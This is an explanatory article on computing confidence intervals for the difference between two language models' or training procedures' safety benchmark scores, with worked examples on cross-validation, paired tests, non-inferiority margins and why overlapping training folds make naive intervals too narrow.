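# Cross-validation confidence intervals for the difference between two models' safety benchmark scores

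## What is compared, and how the usual interval is computed

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts that researchers use to measure how a language model handles requests that could lead to harm. They run two models, or the products of two training methods, on the same prompts and report the difference between the scores. This difference is an estimate, since other prompts or another training run would have given a different number. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that expresses this uncertainty. The usual formulas for the interval assume that the results behind the estimate are independent of one another. Cross-validation breaks this assumption because it uses the same prompts in turn as training data and as test data, so the interval can be too narrow.

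### Safety benchmarks and their scores

An item is one scored unit of a benchmark, usually a prompt with a rule for judging the response. According to the overview in *BioTIER* (2026), HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests on topics such as hate speech, cybercrime and weapons. Their natural score is the share of requests that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would get 100%, so other benchmarks contain benign requests on sensitive subjects and are scored by the share that the model answers. FORTRESS pairs harmful requests with benign ones. Tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training, often report an attack success rate instead. This is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer, so lower is better.

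Developers publish such scores with each new model. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% (±0.73 points) on harmful requests, compared with 96.34% (±0.16 points) for the earlier Claude Opus 5. These margins are small enough for a reader to take the 1.67-point gap seriously. On benign requests, Fable 5.1 refused 0% and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 32.5-point gap hardly needs an interval, unless the set held only a dozen or so requests.

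A difference between two models on one of these scores does little to predict their difference on the others. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found a correlation of −0.03 between the rate at which models refused benign requests and the rate at which they complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of the benign requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. The benchmark OR-Bench had earlier shown a strong link between the two rates across 32 models, so the correlation may depend on which models are tested. A report that gives an interval for a difference therefore has to state which score the interval is for.

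Some researchers combine results on harmful and benign requests into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were warranted. F1 is a ratio rather than an average over items, so the item-by-item formula below does not apply to it directly. The formula does apply to the share of items that a model handles correctly, by refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, because that share is an average over items.

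### Cross-validation

Anthropic and OpenAI compare finished models. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) distinguishes this from comparing learning algorithms, where the interest is in the training procedure rather than any one model it produces. For language models, the training procedure is best defined broadly, as everything that turns data into a model: the base model, the data, the settings, the random seed and any selection among runs.

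To compare two procedures, one has to train models and test them on items not used in training. This is easy when there are enough items to set aside a large test set. But items that need human labels are expensive, and many data sets are small. Eve and colleagues found that among the most-used fifth of the data sets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples. Splitting a small data set once into training and test items leaves few for testing. In the experiments of *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020), the interval from a single split was valid but substantially wider than the alternatives.

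Cross-validation makes fuller use of the same items by using each one for both training and scoring. In k-fold cross-validation, one divides the items at random into k folds of equal size, trains a model on all but the first fold, and scores it on that fold. One then repeats this for each of the other folds, so that every item has one score from a model that never saw it in training. The cross-validation estimate is the average of these scores.

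In an invented example, a team has 1,000 items, some harmful and some benign, each with a suitable response for a model to learn from. Procedures A and B use different methods to fine-tune the same base model, that is, to train it further on a small set of data. The team splits the items into 10 folds of 100. For each fold, A and B each fine-tune the base model on the other 900 items, and the team scores both resulting models on the 100 left out. This takes 20 fine-tuning runs. The results over all 1,000 items are as follows.

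| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 780 | 95 |
| **A wrong** | 65 | 60 |

A handles 87.5% of the items correctly and B 84.5%, a difference of 3 points. The differences in the ten folds, A minus B, are 5, −2, 7, 3, 9, −1, 4, 2, −3 and 6 points, so B scored higher in three folds. The ten differences have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.

The team could also have used repeated random splits, the form of cross-validation that Nadeau and Bengio analyse in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Each split divides the items at random again, say into 900 for training and 100 for testing. Eve and colleagues use this form because they can choose the number of splits independently of the size of the test set. However, after ten such splits, about 35% of the items would never have been in a test set, while about a quarter would have been in two or more.

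### What an interval promises

Many comparisons are reported without an interval. In *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, Chandrahas (2026) describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test of 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

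A 95% confidence interval comes with a promise about repetition. Imagine the team doing the whole study over and over, with new items, new folds and new training runs. Each repetition yields its own interval. The target is the quantity that the interval is meant to cover, and coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains it. The label "95%" is only the nominal coverage, and the actual coverage can be lower. (What exactly has to vary from one repetition to the next depends on the target, which is a choice.)

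Most readers of an interval for the difference between two procedures first check whether it contains zero. If the true difference is zero but the interval excludes it, the team has a false positive and reports that one procedure is better when neither is. The false positive rate is the share of repetitions in which this happens when the true difference is zero, so it equals one minus the coverage. An interval with 95% coverage gives 5% false positives, and one whose coverage has dropped to 80% gives 20%.

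### The two naive intervals

Both of the usual intervals start from paired differences. A and B answer the same items, and some items are hard for both, so treating their scores as two unrelated samples would waste information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the scores item by item and analyzing only the differences. In the example, the difference dᵢ on item i is +1 for the 95 items that only A got right, −1 for the 65 that only B got right, and 0 for the remaining 840.

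The fold-based naive interval treats the k fold differences as k independent measurements. Write Dⱼ for the difference in fold j, D for the mean of the k values and S for their standard deviation:

S = √[ Σ (Dⱼ − D)² / (k − 1) ]

interval: D ± t · S / √k

The multiplier t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the normal distribution's 1.96 because S is a rough estimate when k is small. The interval corresponds to the k-fold cross-validated paired t-test, which finds a significant difference exactly when the interval excludes zero. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) examines this test alongside four others. For ten folds, t is 2.262 and the standard error, S / √k, is 4 / √10, or 1.26 points, so the interval is 3 ± 2.86, or about 0.1 to 5.9 points.

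The item-based naive interval ignores the folds and pools all n per-item differences. With d for their mean, which equals D when the folds are of equal size, and s for their standard deviation:

s = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d)² / (n − 1) ]

interval: d ± 1.96 · s / √n

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) defines the interval in this form for the error of a single model. Miller gives the same formula for paired differences, but for finished models answering questions drawn independently from a larger population, without folds. In the example, s is 39.9 points, so the standard error is 39.9 / √1000, or 1.26 points, and the interval is 3 ± 2.47, about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

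Nearly all of that standard error comes from the 160 items on which A and B disagree. Dietterich's shortcut for estimating it divides the square root of the number of disagreements by the number of items, which here gives √160 / 1000, again 1.26 points. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 1.55 points and the interval would have run from just below 0 to 6.0.

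The fold-based and item-based standard errors agree almost exactly because the spread between folds is about what chance in the items alone would produce. If per-item differences have a standard deviation of 39.9 points, averages over 100 independent items should have one of about 39.9 / √100, or 4.0 points, which matches the spread of the fold averages. This agreement is only weak confirmation of the standard errors, since both calculations use the same 1,000 differences and neither can detect whether the results of different folds tend to rise and fall together from one repetition of the study to the next. The fold-based interval is wider only because its multiplier is 2.262 instead of 1.96.

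### Can the result be trusted?

Both intervals exclude zero, but there is evidence that this is not enough to conclude that A is better. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked fold-based intervals from five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 tabular data sets and found that nominal 95% intervals had an actual coverage of 55%. Part of the shortfall arises because Roth followed the common practice of using 1.96 as the multiplier, where the t distribution for five folds requires 2.776. This alone would lower coverage to about 88% even if the folds were independent. The remaining drop, from about 88% to 55%, is much larger.

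The item-based interval can fail as well. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, in which intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss at the intended rate. The simulation was designed to be a hard case, and like Roth's it concerns one model's score rather than the difference between two. Dietterich's experiments are more relevant because they tested differences. The k-fold t-test had a somewhat elevated false positive rate. The same t formula applied to repeated random splits did so badly that Dietterich advised against ever using it, and Nadeau and Bengio also found in their simulations that it rejected the null hypothesis far too often. None of these studies fine-tuned a language model, so they show that the naive intervals can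 fail, but not by how much they fail here.

Whether the team can trust its result depends first on what the 3 points are meant to estimate. If the claim is only about the models from the twenty runs, averaged for each procedure, the item-based interval is about right, provided that the items are independent and no single training item changes a model much. If the claim is that A would beat B on new training data, both intervals are probably too narrow, because any two of the ten training sets share 800 of their 900 items. With one run per fold, the team also cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the random seed, and if it kept the best of several runs for A but not for B, the comparison favours A. If someone produced the 1,000 items by filling in 100 templates, they carry less information than 1,000 prompts written separately. The example leaves little margin for these problems,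 since widening the fold-based interval by 5%, or the item-based one by 22%, is enough to include zero.

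## First decide what the interval should cover

In the example, procedure A led procedure B by 3 points. That difference can estimate three different quantities, and an interval that covers one of them at the nominal rate may cover another much less often.

### Three targets

Let μ(f) be the average score a fixed model f would get on the whole population of items from which the benchmark's 1,000 were sampled. All three targets are differences between such averages, which nobody can observe directly.

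If the claim is about two finished models, a and b, the target is μ(a) − μ(b). How anyone trained them does not matter.

Cross-validation produces k models per procedure, a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ. The difference in k-fold test error is the average of μ(aⱼ) − μ(bⱼ) over the k folds. Error is the share of items that a model gets wrong, so B's error minus A's equals A's score minus B's. In the example, this difference is the average true lead of the ten A models over the ten B models that the team happened to train.

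The difference in expected score is a property of the procedures themselves. It is E[μ(A(T, ξ))] − E[μ(B(T, ξ))], where T is a random training set of 900 items, ξ is the random seed, and A(T, ξ) is the model A produces from T and ξ. Eve and colleagues define the target this way for a single learning algorithm, provided that any tuning or selection inside the algorithm uses only the training set. If procedure A chose the best of three checkpoints by their results on the held-out fold, that fold would no longer be held out.

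| Target: difference in … | Fixed over repetitions of the study | Changes with each repetition |
|---|---|---|
| score of two finished models | both models, the target | items |
| k-fold test error | both procedures | items, folds, seeds, the target |
| expected score | both procedures, the target | items, folds, seeds |

The difference in k-fold test error is an unusual target because it changes with each repetition. Each repetition trains new models, and the interval only has to contain the average lead of those particular models. Suppose that A and B are equally good on average over training sets, but these 1,000 items happened to suit A, and the ten A models really are 3 points better on average than the ten B models. The item-based interval from 0.5 to 5.5 then covers the difference in k-fold test error but misses the difference in expected score, which is zero. The team could correctly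 conclude that its A models are better on average than its B models, but not that method A is better than method B.

### Dietterich's nine questions

In 1998 Dietterich sorted the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types. The type depends on whether the researcher cares about one application or many, is studying a trained classifier or the algorithm that produces it, wants to estimate accuracy or choose between two candidates, and has enough data for a separate test set. For example, a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells needs the best classifier, because it ships that classifier to customers. If it instead sold an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail, it would need the best algorithm, because every copy would train on different messages.

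Four of the questions concern a choice between two candidates in a single application:

| | Enough items for a separate test set | No items to spare |
|---|---|---|
| **Two finished models** | Question 3: score both on the test set | Question 4: no direct answer |
| **Two training procedures** | Question 7: several separate training sets, one test set | Question 8: cross-validation or other resampling |

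The running example is question 8. If the team now uses each procedure to train one more model, on all 1,000 items, and wants to know which of the two to release, it faces question 4. Dietterich notes that researchers often answer question 8 instead and release the model from the winning procedure. This assumes that A's lead over B does not change much when the number of training items rises from the 900 used in cross-validation to 1,000. Whether A produces safer models in general, on benchmarks and in languages that the team never tried, is question 9. Cross-validation on one benchmark cannot answer that question, however many folds the team uses.

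Dietterich names four sources of variation that an interval may have to account for: the choice of test items, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. Only the test items and labels matter when comparing two finished models, but all four matter when comparing two training procedures. Measuring the effect of training data and random seeds requires running the procedures several times.

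### Cross-validation says little about the model at hand

A cross-validation result may not describe the model that the team will eventually train on all its data. Bates and colleagues examined whether it does for the error of a single model. They write Err_XY for the expected loss on a new item when the model is trained on one particular data set, where X holds the inputs and Y the outcomes. Err is the average of Err_XY over all the data sets of that size that the team might have drawn. Someone who deploys a model usually cares about Err_XY, while a researcher who compares algorithms cares about Err.

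They proved that, for ordinary least squares regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY are independent given the inputs. This holds because the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. Given the inputs, Err_XY depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. Cross-validation on a second data set with the same inputs and freshly drawn outcomes would therefore estimate the first model's error just as well as cross-validation on the first data set.

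How much this matters depends on the size of the model. If the number of coefficients stays fixed while the data set grows, Err and Err_XY come so close together that the distinction hardly matters. If the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the data, the gap remains, and the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY goes to zero. Fine-tuning a language model on 900 items typically adjusts far more parameters than there are items, but it is not least-squares regression, and the proof does not extend to it. The team would still do well to treat its 3 points as an estimate about the procedures and to test any model it means to release on fresh items. (Nested cross-validation, a more expensive scheme, aims its interval at Err_XY.)

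### Two finished models need no folds

Comparing two released models on a benchmark involves no training, so a model's response to an item does not depend on which fold the item is in. There are no training sets to overlap, and the folds only sort the results into groups.

This sorting makes the interval worse. If the example's 1,000 results had come from two finished models, the fold-based interval would still be the wider of the two intervals, and randomly dividing the same items again would typically change its width by about a quarter.

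The item-based interval, from about 0.5 to 5.5 points, is the right one here. Miller gave its formula for finished models, and it is valid for them if the items are independent and neither model saw them in training. McNemar's test, which Dietterich recommends for question 3, uses the same disagreements between the models. Its statistic is (|95 − 65| − 1)² / (95 + 65), or 5.26. If the models were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the difference is statistically significant by this test too. Chandrahas's software library computes both the test and a paired interval from a table of per-item scores.

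In the example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.34 across items, so pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Without pairing, the team would have needed about 1,500 items for the same precision. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items that the model gets right. This rule of thumb is useful for judging a published gap when the per-item results are missing, but it is only approximate. For model A it gives 1.05 points, while the true calculation gives 1.26, because the rule in effect assumes a correlation of about 0.5.

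Unlike older classifiers, a language model samples its responses, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. With one response per item, the paired interval already includes both. Averaging several responses to each item reduces only the prediction noise, which was usually the larger of the two in Wang's comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for significance without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Each item's average counts as a single score, because treating each response as a separate observation would, as Miller warns, violate the assumption of independent draws.

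If a developer cares only about a fixed list of requests that its model must refuse, there is no data noise, and prediction noise is the only uncertainty. If the responses were also deterministic, the 3-point difference would be exact for that list. But most safety benchmarks represent a much larger set of requests that users might send, and for those the ordinary paired interval is the one to report.

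With more than two models, the number of pairs grows quickly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a general model whose simplest case is the paired comparison of two models. In simulations with four equally good models, and therefore six pairs, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. On 1,497 real questions answered by six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. If A and B in the example were two of three models and the team compared all three pairs, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, would raise the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. The interval would become 3 ± 3.02, which just includes zero.

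### Where safety researchers do retrain for each fold

In safety work, cross-validation is most natural when the object under test is a small model that learns from labelled examples. Such models include guard classifiers, which flag harmful prompts or responses, and activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Cross-validation also suits judge models, which grade responses, if a team fine-tunes them on human labels and tests them on the same collection. The same is true of safety fine-tuning on part of a benchmark, as in the running example. Fitting a probe takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning a language model, which may be why recent published examples mostly concern probes and detectors.

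*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) evaluates probes that monitor tool-using agents, with five-fold cross-validation. Performance is measured as AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random unsafe case a higher score than a random safe one. A logistic probe reached 0.853, with an interval from 0.799 to 0.897 that came from resampling the cases 1,000 times. Unless the researchers refit the probe for every resample, such an interval leaves out the effect of drawing other training data, and its target is closer to k-fold test error than to expected score. The study also grouped the folds by user task, so that no task appeared in both training and test data, and the mean over four seeds fell to 0.795. That is just below the interval. Performance on new cases from familiar tasks and performance on new tasks are different targets, and an interval for one need not contain the other. (Resampling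 whole tasks instead of cases gave a wider interval, from 0.767 to 0.920.)

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) is more explicit about what its interval leaves out. It uses probes to detect risky requests and fits a new decision threshold on the training part of each of five folds. Its main analysis computes the interval by resampling the held-out decisions 10,000 times, keeping the thresholds and folds fixed. This interval suits a claim about those five thresholds, but not one about what the fitting method would do with new data.

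Other studies report a spread instead of an interval. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) gives, for one of its safety probes, the standard deviation over 25 results, from five folds on each of five balanced subsamples. This measures how much single results vary. Dividing it by √25 would not give a valid standard error, because the 25 results share much of their data. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) compares several jailbreak detectors by their means and standard deviations over five folds. Two separate standard deviations do not give the uncertainty of the difference, since a fold that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports a bootstrap standard error with three-fold cross-validation, but it avoids overstating what it estimates by presenting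 its result as an upper bound on how well the features separate the classes, not as the performance of a deployed monitor.

None of these error bars is an interval for the difference in expected score between two training procedures. Few published safety comparisons appear to report one. Other fields have examples, such as *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of disease recognition from nervous tissue, which applies the corrected resampled t-test to the differences between image encoders in each fold.

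### Testing for a difference, or for no serious loss

So far the purpose of the interval has been to detect a difference. Developers often want to show instead that a cheaper, faster or newly fine-tuned model is as safe as the one it replaces, but an interval that contains zero does not show this.

Suppose a team plans to replace model A with model B and tests the two finished models on only 100 items. A gets 10 items right that B gets wrong, and B gets 7 right that A gets wrong. B therefore scores 3 points lower, and the 95% interval for B minus A runs from −11.1 to 5.1. The difference is not significant, but the results are also compatible with a loss of 11 points. If the team treated the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety, it could get that evidence most easily by testing very few items.

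*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 35 harmful requests, this was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of these requests at first and 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. A drop of 8.5 points would worry most developers, but this test could not distinguish it from noise. By the same formula, the smallest difference between two finished models that the running example's 1,000 items would reliably detect is 3.5 points, slightly more than the difference observed.

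To show that a new model is not seriously worse, the team must first decide how large a loss it would accept. This is the non-inferiority margin, m. The new model is non-inferior if the whole interval for its score minus the old model's score lies above −m. Equivalence is a stricter condition, under which the interval must also lie below +m. For an error rate of 5% on each side, the convention is to use a 90% interval. (For an attack success rate the signs are reversed.)

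With the full 1,000 items, the 90% interval for B minus A is −3 ± 2.08, or about −5.1 to −0.9. If the margin is 5 points, B narrowly fails. If it is 6, B passes even though it is significantly worse than A, because the whole interval lies between −6 and 0. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's reasoning and use of tools. One scaffold changed the safety scores significantly, but the change stayed within a margin of ±2 points.

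The conclusion then depends on the margin, so the team should fix it before seeing the results and give a reason for it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and found equivalence in only 4 of 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks. The same margin also allows a larger relative increase in harmful requests answered when a model refuses more of them to begin with. A 2-point drop in the refusal rate raises the number answered by a fifteenth if the model initially refused 70%, but doubles it if the model initially refused 98%.

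*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 3 points to study methods that speed up a language model by running fewer of its expert subnetworks. Rerunning the original model with the prompts in a different order changed its score by up to 2.75 points, so a much tighter margin would have been hard to use. One of the speed-up methods raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered under a jailbreak by 18.4 points, while accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell by less than 2 points, so stable accuracy was not evidence of stable safety. The researchers' remedy left a rise of 0.6 to 2.6 points on 889 new requests, and they could show non-inferiority for two of the three models.

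Claims of equivalence without a margin are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. The audit comes with a formula for the number of items needed, assuming that the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · q / m²

Here q is the share of items on which the models disagree. In the example q is 0.16, so a margin of 3 points requires about 1,100 items, 2 points about 2,500 and 1 point about 9,900. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. Singh also uses them for equivalence, but equivalence requires both ends of the interval to fall within the margin, so the chance is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 brings the chance back to 80% and raises the requirement for 2 points to about 3,400 items.

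The same rules apply to the interval for the difference in expected score between two training procedures. If that interval is too narrow, it causes false alarms in a test for a difference and lets a less safe procedure pass a non-inferiority test.

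## Why overlapping training folds make the interval too narrow

In the running example, any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their items. The folds are also linked because the 100 items used to test one fold's models are in the training data of the other nine folds. So if the 1,000 items happen to suit A, all ten differences come out higher than they would on average over new data.

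A shift of this kind does not change the standard deviation of the fold differences. Suppose luck in drawing the items raised every difference in the example by 2 points. Without that luck, the mean would have been 1 instead of 3, but the standard deviation would still have been 4 and the interval would have been just as wide.

Results from different folds can be correlated even when their training sets share no items. Dietterich gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new item the label of the most similar training item, on data with one small cluster of unusual items. In two-fold cross-validation, the whole cluster may land in one half. The model trained on the other half then misclassifies the whole cluster, while the model trained on the half with the cluster may misclassify ordinary items by matching them to it. Both results are therefore worse than if the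 cluster had been split evenly.

### The bias equals the between-fold covariance

Each fold difference Dⱼ is a random variable whose value can change each time the study is repeated. All k differences have the same mean μ, the difference in expected score, and the same variance v. Every pair has the same covariance γ. This is because the team divides the items at random into equal folds, which makes the folds interchangeable.

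The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Among k folds there are k variances and, counting each pair twice, k(k − 1) covariances. Taking the mean divides the sum by k and its variance by k²:

Var(D) = [k·v + k(k − 1)·γ] / k² = v/k + (1 − 1/k)·γ

If the folds were independent, γ would be zero and only v/k would remain. The naive interval uses S²/k as its estimate of this variance. To find what S²/k gives on average, rewrite the sum of squared deviations in S² as Σ Dⱼ² − k·D². Each Dⱼ² has the expectation v + μ², and D² has the expectation Var(D) + μ². The terms in μ² cancel:

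E[Σ (Dⱼ − D)²] = k·v − k·Var(D) = (k − 1)(v − γ)

Dividing by k − 1 gives E[S²] = v − γ. The bias of the naive estimate is its expectation minus the true variance:

(v − γ)/k − v/k − (1 − 1/k)·γ = −γ

So the naive estimate is too small by exactly the between-fold covariance, whatever the number of folds. With ρ = γ/v for the correlation between two folds, the ratio of the true variance to the expected estimate is

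[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ)

Nadeau and Bengio proved the formulas for Var(D) and E[S²] in the first lemma of their paper, for any set of results with equal variances and equal covariances.

A positive correlation makes the mean vary more and the folds differ less, and with ten folds the first effect is much larger. At a correlation of 0.1, the expected S² is 10% below v, while the variance of the mean is 90% above v/k. Dietterich found the same pattern when investigating why the k-fold t statistic was sometimes too large. On synthetic data, overlapping training sets made the variance estimate only slightly too low, but the mean difference was occasionally far from the true difference.

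### The covariance can also be negative

The derivation does not require γ to be positive. Since Var(D) cannot be negative, the only lower limit on ρ is −1/(k − 1), or −1/9 for ten folds. With repeated random splits, γ must be zero or more, as Nadeau and Bengio's lemma also states, because a team can add any number of splits without changing v or γ, and a negative γ would eventually make the formula's variance negative. This argument does not apply to k-fold cross-validation, where adding folds changes the size of the training sets and therefore both v and γ.

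γ might be negative if, for example, A refuses more readily than B and extra harmful items in the training data make A refuse even more. A then does better than B on harmful requests and worse on benign ones, so its lead is larger in a fold that happens to receive many harmful items. But those items also train the other nine A models, which therefore refuse more benign requests. If most items are benign, A's lead shrinks in the other nine folds. When this effect outweighs the contribution of the shared training items, γ is negative and the naive interval is too wide.

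Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, measured such correlations in 609 comparisons, using seven classification algorithms on 29 data sets. For each comparison they drew 300 records 1,000 times. Within a single two-fold cross-validation, where the training sets have no overlap, the correlation between the two results varied around zero. Between results from different divisions of the same records it was positive. (The correlations are for the share of test records on which two classifiers disagreed, which is related to the difference in their scores but not the same.)

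### What a correlation of 0.1 does

Even a correlation of 0.1 between folds makes the interval too narrow. This value is realistic because the corrected resampled t-test assumes it when a study holds out a tenth of its items. With ten results, the ratio above is 1.9 / 0.9, so the true variance is about 2.1 times the naive estimate and the interval should be about 1.45 times as wide.

If the fold results follow a normal distribution, the naive interval contains its target when a t-distributed quantity with 9 degrees of freedom has an absolute value below 2.262 / 1.45, or about 1.56. This happens about 85% of the time, so the false positive rate is about 15% instead of 5%.

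With repeated random splits, the team can collect more than ten results from the same 1,000 items.

| Number of results | True variance of the mean | Naive estimate, on average | Variance understated by a factor of | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.190 v | 0.090 v | 2.1 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.130 v | 0.030 v | 4.3 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.109 v | 0.009 v | 12.1 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.101 v | 0.0009 v | 112 | 15% |

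More splits make the estimate a little more precise, but its variance cannot fall below γ, here 0.1 v, because every split reuses the same items. The naive variance estimate keeps shrinking toward zero in inverse proportion to the number of splits, as if each one brought new data. A team that keeps adding fine-tuning runs will therefore eventually find almost any difference statistically significant, even one due entirely to which items it happened to draw.

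In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error from 1.26 to 1.84 points. The interval would become 3 ± 4.16, or about −1.2 to 7.2. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be just enough for the interval to include zero.

### False positive rates in experiments

Dietterich measured how often the tests found a difference between two equally good algorithms. His first experiment simulated the algorithms by assigning each item one probability that A would get it wrong and another that B would. In the version that Yang and colleagues later reran, A had an error probability of 5% on one half of the population and 15% on the other, and B had the reverse, so both had an average error rate of 10%. But a sample of 300 items usually contains more from one half than from the other, which makes one algorithm look better.

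When one model leads by chance in a sample, random splits of that sample tend to show the same lead. The resampled t-test applies the ordinary t formula to repeated random splits, as if each were new evidence. In Dietterich's experiments, its false positive rate was well above 5% and rose with the number of splits. The k-fold t-test's rate did not rise this way with the number of folds.

The variance ratio explains this result. Dietterich drew new errors for each test set, so only the mix of items carried over between splits. With 200 items for training and 100 for testing, this produces a correlation of about 0.02. Under the formula, even this small correlation gives a false positive rate of about 11% with 30 splits and 24% with 100.

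Yang and colleagues instead generated the errors once for each data set and reused them in every split. Two random test sets that each contain a third of the records share, on average, a third of their records, so the correlation is one third. For the 15 splits they used, the formula gives a false positive rate of 47%, and they measured 47.8%.

The 10-fold t-test did well in this simulation, with a false positive rate of 4.3% in the rerun. This is weak evidence that the test is reliable, because the simulation trained no models. Dietterich added a small random amount to the error probabilities in each fold to imitate training sets of varying quality, but noted that this did not model the effect of overlap.

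For a more realistic test, Dietterich compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on three data sets. They were not equally accurate, so Dietterich handicapped the better one until their average error rates matched. The 10-fold t-test was now the only one of the four remaining tests with a false positive rate above 5%. At its worst the rate was about twice that. (Dietterich had already dropped the resampled t-test.)

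Yang and colleagues ran both tests on four data sets with real training. In each case they chose the settings so that the two algorithms had the same true error rate.

| Data and algorithms compared | Resampled t-test, 15 splits | 10-fold t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated errors, no training | 47.8% | 4.3% |
| Synthetic points in six classes: decision tree and nearest neighbour | 27.2% | 7.6% |
| Synthetic points in two classes: logistic regression and always guessing the commonest class | 31.2% | 10.9% |
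| Images of letters, described by 16 measurements: decision tree and nearest neighbour | 38.5% | 14.2% |
| Images of handwritten digits: two identical neural networks | 25.0% | 9.0% |

The last row is the closest to a comparison of fine-tuning methods. The researchers compared a neural network with a version that used dropout, which randomly disables connections during training. To measure the false positive rate, they set the dropout to zero, so the two procedures were the same. The 10-fold t-test still found a significant difference in 9 of 100 data sets. With so few data sets, that test's true rate could be close to 5%, but the resampled t-test's 25 in 100 is far too high to be chance.

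If between-fold covariance were the only problem with the 10-fold t-test, its false positive rates in the four rows with real training would correspond to correlations between about 0.03 and 0.09. These correlations are small, but even the lowest is more than enough to overturn the running example's result. Using the pooled items does not avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues also ran a z-test that, like the item-based naive interval, estimates its variance from the individual held-out results. Its false positive rates on the same four data sets ranged from 6.2% to 10.6%.

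The 10-fold t-test was the best of Dietterich's tests at detecting real differences, and Dietterich recommends it when missing a real difference would be worse than a false alarm. Some of that sensitivity comes from its interval being too narrow, which makes the interval more likely to exclude zero whether or not a difference exists. A safety team could still use the test to screen for possible regressions if it checked each alarm on new benchmark items, but it should not use the test as final evidence that one training method is safer.

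### Why one cross-validation cannot reveal the covariance

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula can estimate γ from the results without bias for every distribution of the data. Adding an estimate of γ to the naive estimate therefore cannot remove its bias in every case. The proof covers both the error of a single algorithm and paired differences between two.

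They start from the individual items. In the example there are 1,000 per-item differences dᵢ, and a table of the covariances between them has a million entries. If the items are independent draws and their order has no influence on training, these entries take only three values:

- σ², the variance of a single item's difference, appears 1,000 times.
- ω, the within-fold covariance, appears 99,000 times. It arises because the same pair of trained models answers all the items in a fold.
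- γ, the between-fold covariance, appears 900,000 times. It arises from the common training items and from the use of each fold's test items to train the other models.

This γ is the same quantity as in the derivation from fold results. Write h for the number of items in a fold. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is then

Var(D) = [σ² + (h − 1)·ω + (n − h)·γ] / n

which in the example is 0.001 σ² + 0.099 ω + 0.9 γ. The large weight on γ explains how a very weak dependence can do so much damage. A correlation of 0.1 between folds corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.001 between two items in different folds.

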